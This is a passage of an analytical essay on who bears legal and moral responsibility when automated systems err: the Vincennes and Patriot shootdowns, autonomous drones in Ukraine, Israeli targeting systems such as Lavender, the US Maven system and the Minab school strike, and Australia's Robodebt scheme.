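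The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This would have suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even a tiny error rate could produce a false target, for the same reason that most fraud alerts are wrong when fraud is rare. The board wanted operators to have more control, though it judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles did any damage.

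The board also found that the main system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly in many exercises, and it was puzzled by the lack of will to fix it. This bears on the argument that no one may be responsible for what a machine decides. The crew could not have known that the Tornado was friendly, but people higher up, whom neither public summary names, knew that the identification system was unreliable and had years to act.

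### Later mistakes in air defence

A similar error occurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea during operations against the Houthis in Yemen. Both crew members ejected and survived.

In January 2020, an Iranian missile unit near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. Iranian investigators reported that the unit had failed to realign its system after moving it, so the airliner appeared to come from the wrong direction. They also reported that the operator fired without approval. In 2023, an Iranian court convicted ten members of the armed forces and gave the unit's commander the longest sentence. Relatives of the dead objected that the trial had spared senior officers.

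### The moral crumple zone

Those relatives feared what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, even though that person had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisations behind it.

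One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators acted on that false indication and made the accident worse, and many accounts then attributed the accident to human error.

The Vincennes case partly fits Elish's idea. When Fogarty's findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the blame fell on the sailors rather than Aegis. The sailor who misread the transponder code was using equipment that made the mistake easy. The petty officer who reported that the aircraft was descending had more control, because the correct altitude was on his console. Although the crew was blamed, the Navy punished none of them.

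The Patriot investigations do not fit Elish's term "moral crumple zone". The British board listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the training and the planning of air routes, and accepted that the crew had followed the rules. In the Iranian case, the man at the launcher received the heaviest punishment. But Iran said he fired without permission, which would mean he had more control than Elish's term implies, though his superiors stood to benefit from that account.

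Four accidents are too few to establish a pattern, but the outcome seems to depend on who investigates and what they want to protect. An armed force that wants its crews to fire quickly next time has a reason not to punish them. A welfare agency has less reason to protect a caseworker who signs every flag, and she would be convenient to blame if a newspaper reported the farm worker's case.

### War crimes and honest mistakes

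The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court (ICC), did not exist in 1988, and the United States has never joined it. Even if its rules applied to Vincennes, a conviction would look very unlikely. Article 30 normally requires "intent and knowledge". A person intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Rogers meant to destroy an aircraft that he thought was a fighter. If he honestly believed this, he did not intend to attack civilians, and the treaty does not require the belief to have been reasonable.

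Recklessness is usually not enough for a conviction under Article 30 either. ICC judges took this view in an early decision in the case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia had accepted recklessness in cases of attacks on civilians. The commander who saw photographs of drilling trucks in the valley and launched her munition anyway would be morally to blame but might well be innocent under Article 30.

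Repeated use complicates this. The munition has an 11 percent chance of striking a civilian truck during a two-hour flight. A commander who launches it once knows that civilians might die, but not that they will. If she launches it 100 times, she should expect about 11 such strikes, and at least one is almost certain. A prosecutor could argue that she knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of her campaign, and her lawyer would reply that each launch was a separate attack. Article 30 does not specify how many launches a court should consider together. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the commander directed the attacks at civilians, or knew that the harm to them would be clearly excessive.

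The law of war crimes would hardly apply to the Patriot crews, because it mainly protects civilians and the enemy's soldiers, not a country's allies. National military law can go further and punish negligence. American service members, for example, can be charged with neglecting their duties, but prosecutors have little basis for a case when investigators find no negligence, as Fogarty did.

### When commanders answer for others

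Article 28 makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the crimes or have them investigated. This applies only if the commanders knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing crimes or were about to.

The admiral in charge of the Gulf task force agreed to let Vincennes fire after a warning. He had no live data link, so he couldn't check the ship's reports. Whether he should have known better would not matter under Article 28, which applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an honest mistake by Rogers would not be one.

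Article 28 is harder to apply to autonomous weapons because a munition cannot commit a crime. A commander who carelessly fails to notice that her soldiers are murdering prisoners can be guilty under Article 28, because it is enough that she should have known. If she carelessly launches a munition that kills the same prisoners, Article 28 does not apply, and she is not guilty under Article 30 because she did not intend to kill them. Article 28 would still cover her if she ignored an officer who was deliberately using munitions against civilians.

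### Compensation without a ruling

A state can be held responsible even if no one is convicted. Iran brought a case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states. The governments settled, so the judges never decided whether the attack was unlawful. The case record, *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, shows that the two governments jointly ended the case on 22 February 1996, more than seven years after the deaths.

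In the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the United States expressed deep regret and agreed to pay $131.8 million to settle this and other disputes. The heirs of the 248 Iranian victims were to receive $61.8 million of it, about $249,000 per victim. Under its terms, the agreement cannot be used as a legal precedent. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016) explains that the payment was *ex gratia*, made without accepting a legal duty to pay. A US Department of Justice opinion similarly describes the president's earlier offer to the families as a humanitarian gesture.

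The families therefore got money and an expression of regret, but no ruling on whether the United States had broken the law. They also depended on their government to sue, because individuals cannot bring cases at the ICJ. If a state bombs its own citizens by mistake, or kills people whose government wants to avoid a dispute, there may be nobody to bring the case.

### Suing the makers

Some relatives of the passengers sued the United States and several companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case. American law bars claims against the government over combat activities in wartime, and the judges held that nobody, including the companies, owes reasonable care to the people at whom the armed forces direct authorised force. The relatives therefore had no chance to prove at trial that a better display would have saved the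 passengers.

Makers have a second defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the US Supreme Court decided six days before the Vincennes shootdown, the judges protected a military supplier from claims over a design if three conditions hold:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment met them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

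The third condition resembles Sparrow's argument that programmers who warn the buyer pass on the risk. But the buyer here is a government, which victims often cannot sue. American courts also bar claims against the government for deaths that arise from military service, and this rule would normally apply to a pilot like White. Each possible defendant may therefore have a good legal defence, which would leave the victims to bear the loss.

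British law has gone a little further. In *Smith v. Ministry of Defence* (2013), the UK Supreme Court allowed survivors and relatives to pursue claims over friendly fire between British tanks in Iraq. The claimants argued that the ministry should have provided better identification equipment and training long before the battle. The judges distinguished decisions made under fire, which courts should leave alone, from earlier decisions about equipment. That distinction applies well to automated weapons, because engineers and officials make most of the important choices about them well before anyone fires.

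### Whether existing law is enough

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic used obstacles like these to argue for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. *Mind the Gap* (2015) accepts that a commander who deliberately used such a weapon to kill civilians would be guilty. It focuses on unlawful killings that nobody intended or could have foreseen. It argues that nobody would have the guilty mind that a crime requires, command responsibility would not fit a machine, and civil claims would usually fail because of immunity or the difficulty of proving a defect. Human Rights Watch also rejects no-fault compensation as a full answer, because it does not condemn anyone or deter wrongdoing as a conviction would.

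The legal scholar Michael Schmitt argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) that a human can be responsible for a strike even if no human is involved in carrying it out. Someone who programs a weapon to commit war crimes is accountable for them, and so is a commander who knows or should know about the programming and does nothing. Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer, likewise argues in *Accountability and Autonomous Weapons: Much Ado About Nothing?* (2016) that existing law is adequate.

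Schmitt is right about people who knowingly misuse a weapon, but his examples don't cover a munition that mistakes a well-drilling truck for a rocket launcher. Human Rights Watch is right that such a strike may leave nobody to convict, but the same was true of Flight 655, where a human fired the missiles. Criminal law has always excused honest mistakes in war, so this gap in accountability is older than autonomous weapons. The weapons could make it much larger, because an army can launch many of them and the same excuse would apply to each strike. A ban would prevent that growth, but it would not address mistaken killings by the crew of a ship or a Patriot battery.

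### War torts

The American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposes filling the gap with tort law, which requires compensation for civil wrongs, rather than criminal law. *War Torts* (2016) argues that states should be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even if no individual acted intentionally or recklessly. Her 2022 article of the same name extends the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks and to all weapons.

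Under such a scheme, the relatives of the passengers on Flight 655 would have had to prove only that an American missile destroyed the aircraft, not that Rogers was careless or the display was poor. The scheme would also give states a financial reason to prevent errors. If the Pentagon had to pay for every wrongful strike on civilians, it would have more reason to repair a faulty identification system instead of leaving it for years.

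The scheme faces several serious objections. A rich state might treat the payments as a modest cost of fighting. Poorer states might be unable to pay, or might refuse, and it is hard to see who could make a state pay during a war. Claimants would still have to prove whose weapon it was, which is difficult when several forces use the same drone. Like any compensation fund, the scheme would leave families without an explanation unless criminal trials and inquiries continued alongside it. States would have to agree to the scheme, perhaps as an addition to the instrument they are discussing at the UN, and those that expect to use the most autonomous weapons have the least reason to agree.

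### Two reports from Ukraine

Two events in 2026 may have involved weapons that selected targets with no human able to intervene. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a commentary by the researcher Ayeza Areej, describes both.

Ukrainian forces used ten AI-controlled "Terminator" drones to find and attack targets, according to a report published on 10 June. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said the drones lost their communications link, chose targets using their own software, and reportedly killed Russian soldiers. He may benefit if buyers believe such drones work without a link. Without flight records or footage that outsiders can examine, his claim is possible but unconfirmed.

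The second event left deaths and physical remains, which are stronger evidence than a developer's account. In July, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine. Ukrainians found an Nvidia chip and cameras in the wreckage, but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator. Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that the drone had guided itself all the way. However, Ukraine is a party to the war, and an antenna could have broken off in the explosion.

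Even if the drone had no antenna, a person could still have chosen its target by programming in the coordinates of a building. The cameras and chip may only have helped it navigate when jamming blocked satellite signals. In that case, the drone would be closer to a cruise missile than to an autonomous weapon. Investigators would need the chip's software to determine whether it searched for people or vehicles or only compared the ground with a map.

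This difference affects who is responsible. If a Russian officer entered the coordinates of a building he knew was a home, he intended to attack civilians, and Article 30 would not protect him. Ukraine joined the ICC in 2025, so the court can try such cases. If the officer sent the drone to search a city for military vehicles and it selected the wrong target, he could claim a mistake. A prosecutor would reply that anyone who launches such a weapon over a city must expect it to encounter civilians. In both cases Russia would be responsible as a state. The families could register a claim with the Register of Damage for Ukraine, which the Council of Europe set up in 2023, but the register only records claims and does not pay them.

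There may have been no wrong in the June case, because enemy soldiers are normally lawful targets. That would change if one of them was trying to surrender, but no operator could have seen this because the link was down.

### What accident records leave out

Investigators step in when someone dies or an aircraft is lost. If a Patriot battery labels a friendly jet as a missile and the label changes after 20 seconds, the crew may never report it. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot batteries had millions of chances to observe friendly aircraft in 2003, but its public summary doesn't count the false labels that did no harm. Without that count, outsiders cannot tell whether the two shootdowns were isolated events or the result of a common fault that usually did no harm.

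Near misses also show what prevents accidents. The frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles from Vincennes, tracked the same airliner, and its captain judged it harmless. His decision was easier because the airliner was not flying towards his ship. We know about his judgment only because Vincennes fired, since a correct decision not to shoot would not ordinarily have been investigated. The exhibits in the Vincennes investigation include messages about an incident involving a British airliner and an American embassy's apology for such an incident, which suggests that crews had other troubling encounters with civil aircraft in the Gulf.

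Secrecy removes more of the evidence. The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, so the public has only a summary of a few pages on three incidents. Censors blacked out most of the names and some of the technical findings in the Vincennes report. Iran did not hand over the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage. Researchers therefore see mainly the accidents that a government could not hide, as described by the government whose forces were involved.

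Equipment also fails to record some important information. Aegis recorded the airliner's altitude second by second, and the tapes show which buttons some operators pressed, but investigators could not recover what Rogers and his two senior officers did at their consoles.

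## Reporting on target-generation systems in Gaza and Iran

Outsiders rely on leaked documents, spokesmen's statements, and interviews with anonymous officers to learn about the software that Israeli and American forces have used to draw up targets in Gaza and Iran. They have nothing comparable to the ship's data tapes and crew testimony that investigators of the Vincennes shootdown had. Some of the targeting software scores a whole population, as a benefit agency's fraud model does, but a high score can lead to an air strike.

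### From phone records to a list of suspects

Phone records show who called whom, when, and from roughly where. This *metadata* doesn't include what anyone said, but software can process it for millions of people. An intelligence agency starts with the phones of people it believes are militants and gives high scores to other phones used in similar ways, for instance by people who travel the same routes or often change SIM cards. Even a correct match can mislead, because a man may have lent his phone to his brother or may have an innocent reason to travel as militants do.

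The United States killed people on such evidence long before the current interest in AI. Michael Hayden, a former head of the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata." American drone crews also carried out *signature strikes* in Pakistan and Yemen, in which they attacked unidentified men because their "pattern of life", such as visits to certain compounds, resembled that of militants.

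SKYNET was an NSA program that searched the records of about 55 million Pakistani mobile phones for al-Qaeda couriers. In 2015, The Intercept published slides about it that Edward Snowden had leaked. In the best test described in the slides, the program missed half of the known couriers and wrongly flagged 0.008 percent of other people. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 4,400 people out of 55 million, probably far more than the number of couriers. The NSA also had only seven known couriers to train and test the program on.

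One of the highest scores belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose job included meeting militants. The slides contain no evidence that a score alone ever led to a strike and do not identify who would have had to approve one. Zaidan sued the US government, but in 2018 a judge dismissed his claim because he could not plausibly show that he was on a kill list.

### The Gospel and Lavender

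Most of the public evidence about Israel's systems comes from two Israeli sister publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, whose journalists interviewed current and former intelligence officers. Their first investigation, +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), described the Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, a system that proposes buildings to bomb. The Conversation repeats a source's statement that the Gospel generates targets "almost automatically". Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said on the record that such a system had produced 100 targets a day in 2021, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

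Lavender scores people instead of buildings. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), by the journalist Yuval Abraham, draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said engineers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and it then rated most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses could raise someone's score. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the army when a man marked as a suspect entered his family's home.

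The officers' testimony suggests that humans made several separate decisions before a strike:

| Decision | Who reportedly made it | What they reportedly knew |
|---|---|---|
| To adopt Lavender's names without a thorough check of each | Senior officers, about two weeks into the war | A check of several hundred names had found about 90 percent correct |
| To approve a particular name | An intelligence officer, often in about 20 seconds | Little except whether the target was male |
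| To strike at a particular time | Officers who received an alert | The man had gone home, sometimes hours earlier |
| To accept civilian deaths | Senior officers, who set a limit of 15 or 20 for each junior militant | A calculated estimate of how many people were in the building |

The reported error rate is more informative than a typical supplier's claim, because the officers checked names that Lavender had already flagged. If 10 percent of 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. A sample of 300 would put the true number between about 2,400 and 5,000. But the officers could compare the names only with the army's own intelligence, which may have contained the same mistakes. The sources also said the number of people on the list changed with the threshold, so an error rate measured one week might not have applied the next.

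Lavender reportedly misidentified as militants, among others, police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a militant's name or had his old phone. Most of these people would have been men, so an officer who checked only that the target was male would have approved most of the mistakes. According to an extract published by Longreads (2024), one source said staff often served only as a "rubber stamp".

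Much of the harm the officers describe did not depend on Lavender misidentifying people, however. The rule accepted 15 civilian deaths for one junior militant, so a strike on the home of a correctly identified man could still have killed his parents, wife and children without breaking it. The people who set the limit had deliberated, at most, about a class of militants and not about the particular family.

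The estimate of how many people were inside a house was also crude. According to +972's sources, software took the number of people who had lived there before the war and reduced it by the share of residents who had left the neighbourhood. If half had left, a house of ten people counted as five, even if all ten were still there. Human Rights Watch (2024) describes a related tool that monitors evacuation through the location of phones relative to cell towers. Such a tool may count people as gone when a power failure keeps them from charging their phones.

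### The Israeli army's denial

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. The Washington Times (2024) quotes its statement that information systems are "merely tools for analysts in the target identification process". The army added that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that attacking it would be lawful. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a legal analysis in Opinio Juris, reports that the army also rejected "outright" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

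The army's statement and the officers' testimony partly concern different things, since an order can require an independent examination even if an officer with dozens of names to review spends 20 seconds on each. To find out whether officers obeyed the order, an investigator would need records of which files they opened and for how long.

+972 Magazine and the Israeli army contradict each other on whether software predicts who is a militant. The magazine cites a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University in which an Israeli officer described a system that found dangerous people by their similarity to known militants. He did not call it Lavender, but the lecture is evidence against the army's blanket denial because he spoke openly, as an official.

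The six officers are anonymous, and a journalist chose which of their statements to publish. Their accounts are more credible because they described their own part in the killings, which they had little obvious reason to invent. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the army gives outsiders access to its systems. It still finds that the evidence suggests the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

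### Later evidence from Gaza

Later reporting by The New York Times supports what +972's sources said about the limit on civilian deaths, though it does not confirm how officers used Lavender. The newspaper reported in December 2024 that an order from the first day of the war had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. Its reporters reviewed military documents and interviewed soldiers, and the army acknowledged that its rules had changed.

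In February 2025, the Associated Press reported a case in which a human check caught a mistake. An Israeli intelligence officer said that software had linked several people to a spreadsheet of about 1,000 names, titled "finals" in Arabic. It was a list of pupils taking school exams. The officer said the spreadsheet was the only incriminating evidence, and that the people on it could have been wrongly flagged if he had not noticed the mistake. He noticed it because he opened the document and could tell what it was, which nobody could have done from a score alone.

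In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's signals intelligence unit had stored recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Intelligence sources said officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes. If the reports are correct, the army was collecting the content of ordinary people's conversations as well as metadata.

The same outlets reported that month on a classified Israeli database of 47,653 alleged militants. By May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry counted about 53,000 deaths. The journalists concluded that about 83 percent of the dead were civilians. That estimate could be too high, because some of the dead may have been fighters whom Israel had not identified. The army said the figures were wrong. The database can't show how many deaths followed from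 a recommendation by Lavender or the Gospel.

There is no public record of Israel disciplining anyone for relying on Lavender, but it dismissed two officers within days of a drone attack in April 2024 that killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers. The victims of that attack included foreigners, their vehicles were marked, and their employer could establish what had happened. When a night strike kills a family at home, surviving relatives usually have no way to learn why the army chose the house.

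### Maven before the Iran war

The American equivalent began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to automatically find people and vehicles in drone footage. Google was an early partner but left after more than 3,000 employees signed a letter of protest, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Palantir, a data analytics company, took over. Its Maven Smart System puts information from drones, satellites, radar and intelligence reports on a single map.

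One of the earliest deadly strikes linked to Maven took place in October 2019 near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) bases its account partly on a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

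A human approved this strike, and nothing in the account suggests that Maven classified the men as hostile. But without the software, the commander would have had no decision to make about that vehicle. Software that finds more objects gives people more cases to judge, but detecting a vehicle does not reveal who is inside. Outsiders do not know what else convinced the commander that the vehicle was a threat.

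Shabibi also looks at Somalia, where American forces introduced Maven in December 2017. In a longer version, *Maven's dawn* (2026), he reports that the official who led Maven's integration called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than other American conflicts. Shabibi argues that harm to civilians rose after Maven arrived and that no evidence supports the claim that it made targeting more accurate. However, the Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia earlier in 2017, so the rise does not establish that Maven was the cause. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven remains classified, which leaves both critics and supporters without public evidence of whether the software caused or prevented harm.

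### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Homeland Security Newswire. Later totals differ somewhat. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 13,000 by the end of the first month, while Democracy Now! cited a Trump administration figure of 11,000 on the war's 32nd day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes.

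Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has confirmed that AI helped his staff process large amounts of information, and says humans kept final authority over what to attack and when. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that published reports do not establish that AI decided on any attack by itself.

Press reports go further than Cooper. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), Maven classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles plans for strikes. It reportedly uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each. Anthropic was in dispute with the Pentagon over such uses. If Maven does draft these justifications, a military lawyer may start from a finished argument that the strike is lawful,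 and automation bias could discourage her from looking for reasons against it.

Planners had prepared many of the targets before the war, so the rate of a thousand strikes in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds, does not show how long anyone had to consider each target. A claim by Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, gives a better idea. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If that person worked 12 hours a day, that would be about five minutes per target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, so he had a reason to exaggerate.

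### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military Times reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials.

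The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images show that by about 2017 walls and entrances separated it from the base. An image from 2018 shows a football pitch, painted walls and play markings. The school also had a website and was active on social media. But the main American intelligence database still listed the site as military.

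A Bloomberg investigation, carried by the Los Angeles Times, draws on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon inquiry to reconstruct how the mistake went uncorrected. An analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. Planners fed the old classification into Maven, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven helped cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Centcom staff expected the software to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why the staff expected this.

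The evidence for these points varies in strength:

| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have; the US government has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The site had visibly become a school | Commercial satellite images and the school's own website |
| Planners used images about seven years old | A New York Times report, cited in The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* |
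| An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 | Unnamed officials |
| Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven | Unnamed officials; Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault |
| Humans kept the final decision | Admiral Cooper, on the record |

The normal process involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Any of them could have asked whether the building was still a barracks, but each could have assumed that someone earlier had checked. They may all have relied on the same outdated record. The commander who approved the final list had authority over the strike but may never have seen a recent picture of the building.

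According to the officials' account of Minab, staff apparently treated the absence of a warning from Maven as evidence that the intelligence was current, but the software had not been set up to check the intelligence's age. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it. That may be correct contractually, but someone should have made sure that the people approving strikes knew it.

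Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent, and Centcom's team from ten people to one. According to the officials, no one on the team reviewed the Minab site before the strike, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the team. A review would have given someone the job of checking for a school, but the officials don't know whether it would have caught the mistake.

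### Whether such software can make strikes safer

Armed forces have a serious case for these tools, because people without AI have made similar mistakes. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners had the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to catch such errors did not show that the embassy had moved to that site. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after staff misidentified their target. Former military officials quoted by Military Times blame the Minab strike on people who failed to update the data, not on AI.

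Software could also compare more records than any analyst has time to read. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, so it seems well suited to noticing when a site's old classification conflicts with a new football pitch there. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and looks for reasons to reject it. A person familiar with this work told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. This account is the best evidence that such software can add a check, though it comes from one anonymous source. It also suggests that Centcom could have had the check earlier if someone had asked for it.

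Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg reported in 2024. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad conditions such as poor weather. In 2021, an experimental Air Force program was right about 25 percent of the time but reported 90 percent confidence. These figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, and they measure only how well systems recognise objects in images. At Minab, the image may have been clear but years out of date, a problem that better object recognition would not have fixed.

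Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, thinks automatic targeting suits large attacks on uncamouflaged targets, which could include fixed bases like many of those in Iran. His company still leaves the decision to strike to a human operator. That rule alone would not have saved the school, because an operator who receives only coordinates cannot tell what is at that location.

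Commanders could use the time that software saves to check each target or to attack more targets. O'Connor quotes Steven Feldstein, a former American official, who says that armed forces use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible. This is consistent with the Bloomberg account, in which an order for an overwhelming assault shortened the time available to finalise targets, and the Pentagon had reduced the staff who might have used any spare time to look for civilians.

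### Who has answered for Minab

A UN fact-finding mission reported in September 2026 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond negligence". The mission reached the same conclusion about another American strike that day, which killed 22 people in a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. A White House spokeswoman responded that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

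The UN finding is not binding, and no court has ruled on it. The International Criminal Court has no obvious basis for jurisdiction, because neither Iran nor the United States is a member. A prosecutor would also have to prove what a particular person knew, which is difficult when the relevant warning was stored in a separate database.

Karen Gibson, a retired general who once headed intelligence at Centcom, said in March that "a commander somewhere will ultimately be held responsible", not a machine or a software engineer. By mid-October, the Pentagon had not publicly held any commander responsible. Its inquiry into the school strike in Iran began in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the findings until after the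 congressional elections at the earliest.

More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked in March whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. A defence bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee its final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon maintains that the investigation is ongoing, so it could still delay the report under that wording.

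## Official inquiries into automated government decisions

The Pentagon can withhold its findings on the Minab strike because it is investigating itself. Outside investigators have examined some welfare agencies that automated their decisions, and could demand internal emails and question officials under oath. Their reports are better evidence of what people knew at the time than leaked slides or anonymous interviews.

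Australia has the fullest record. Its government tried to recover supposed overpayments of benefits through a largely automated scheme known as Robodebt. In August 2022, a later government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. The commission obtained over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Austaxpolicy's *Robodebt Royal Commission releases final report*.

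### How Robodebt turned annual pay into debts

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so that support arrives when people need it. But the tax office could give the Department of Human Services only the total an employer had paid someone over a longer period, often a whole year. According to the commission's overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, software compared this total with the income the recipient had declared. If the two differed and the recipient did not explain why, the software divided the total evenly across the fortnights in that period and recalculated the benefit.

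Suppose the farm worker from earlier sections lived in Australia. She earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, when she earned nothing. She declared everything correctly and owes nothing, but the software would average her income to $500 in every fortnight. Under a simplified rule that lets her earn $100 a fortnight and then cuts her benefit by 50 cents for each further dollar, it would calculate an overpayment of $200 in each of the 13 fortnights, or $2,600. The scheme's 10 percent penalty would raise the debt to $2,860.

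Averaging gives the right answer if someone earned the same amount every fortnight and the employer's dates were exact, but benefit recipients often have irregular work. An expert who reported to the commission explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging is especially likely to be wrong for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

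### From compliance officers to recipients

Human Services had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt, and treated a discrepancy as the start of an investigation. Each year, compliance officers chose about 20,000 files that were most likely to contain a large overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for more precise pay records. For Robodebt, the department planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years, about 14 times the old rate. The promised savings depended on completing most of these reviews without an officer.

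Recipients now had to do the investigating and prove what they had earned as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months and some employers had closed. The department left the compliance division's phone number off its letters to get people to respond online. Some recipients logged in and confirmed the annual total, as the letter instructed, without being warned that the software would average it and charge them.

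Only about 40 percent of recipients made contact in the 2015 pilots. According to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the commission concluded that officials could have expected 60 percent of the planned reviews to produce debts that were probably inaccurate. By the department's own figures for January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 76 percent (99,404) of the people who had gone through the online system.

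The remaining staff had little power to correct these mistakes. A whistleblower reported in early 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. The claims were described as incorrect in a media statement, even though the department was introducing a manual check. The commission took that check as tacit confirmation that some of the complaints were valid.

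The people who wrote the averaging rule had taken over part of the officers' discretion, but nobody now had the job of finding out what a particular person had earned, unless the recipient could do it.

### What officials knew

The compelled documents let the commission match warnings with what officials did about them.

| When | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The Cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way officials assessed income would stay the same |
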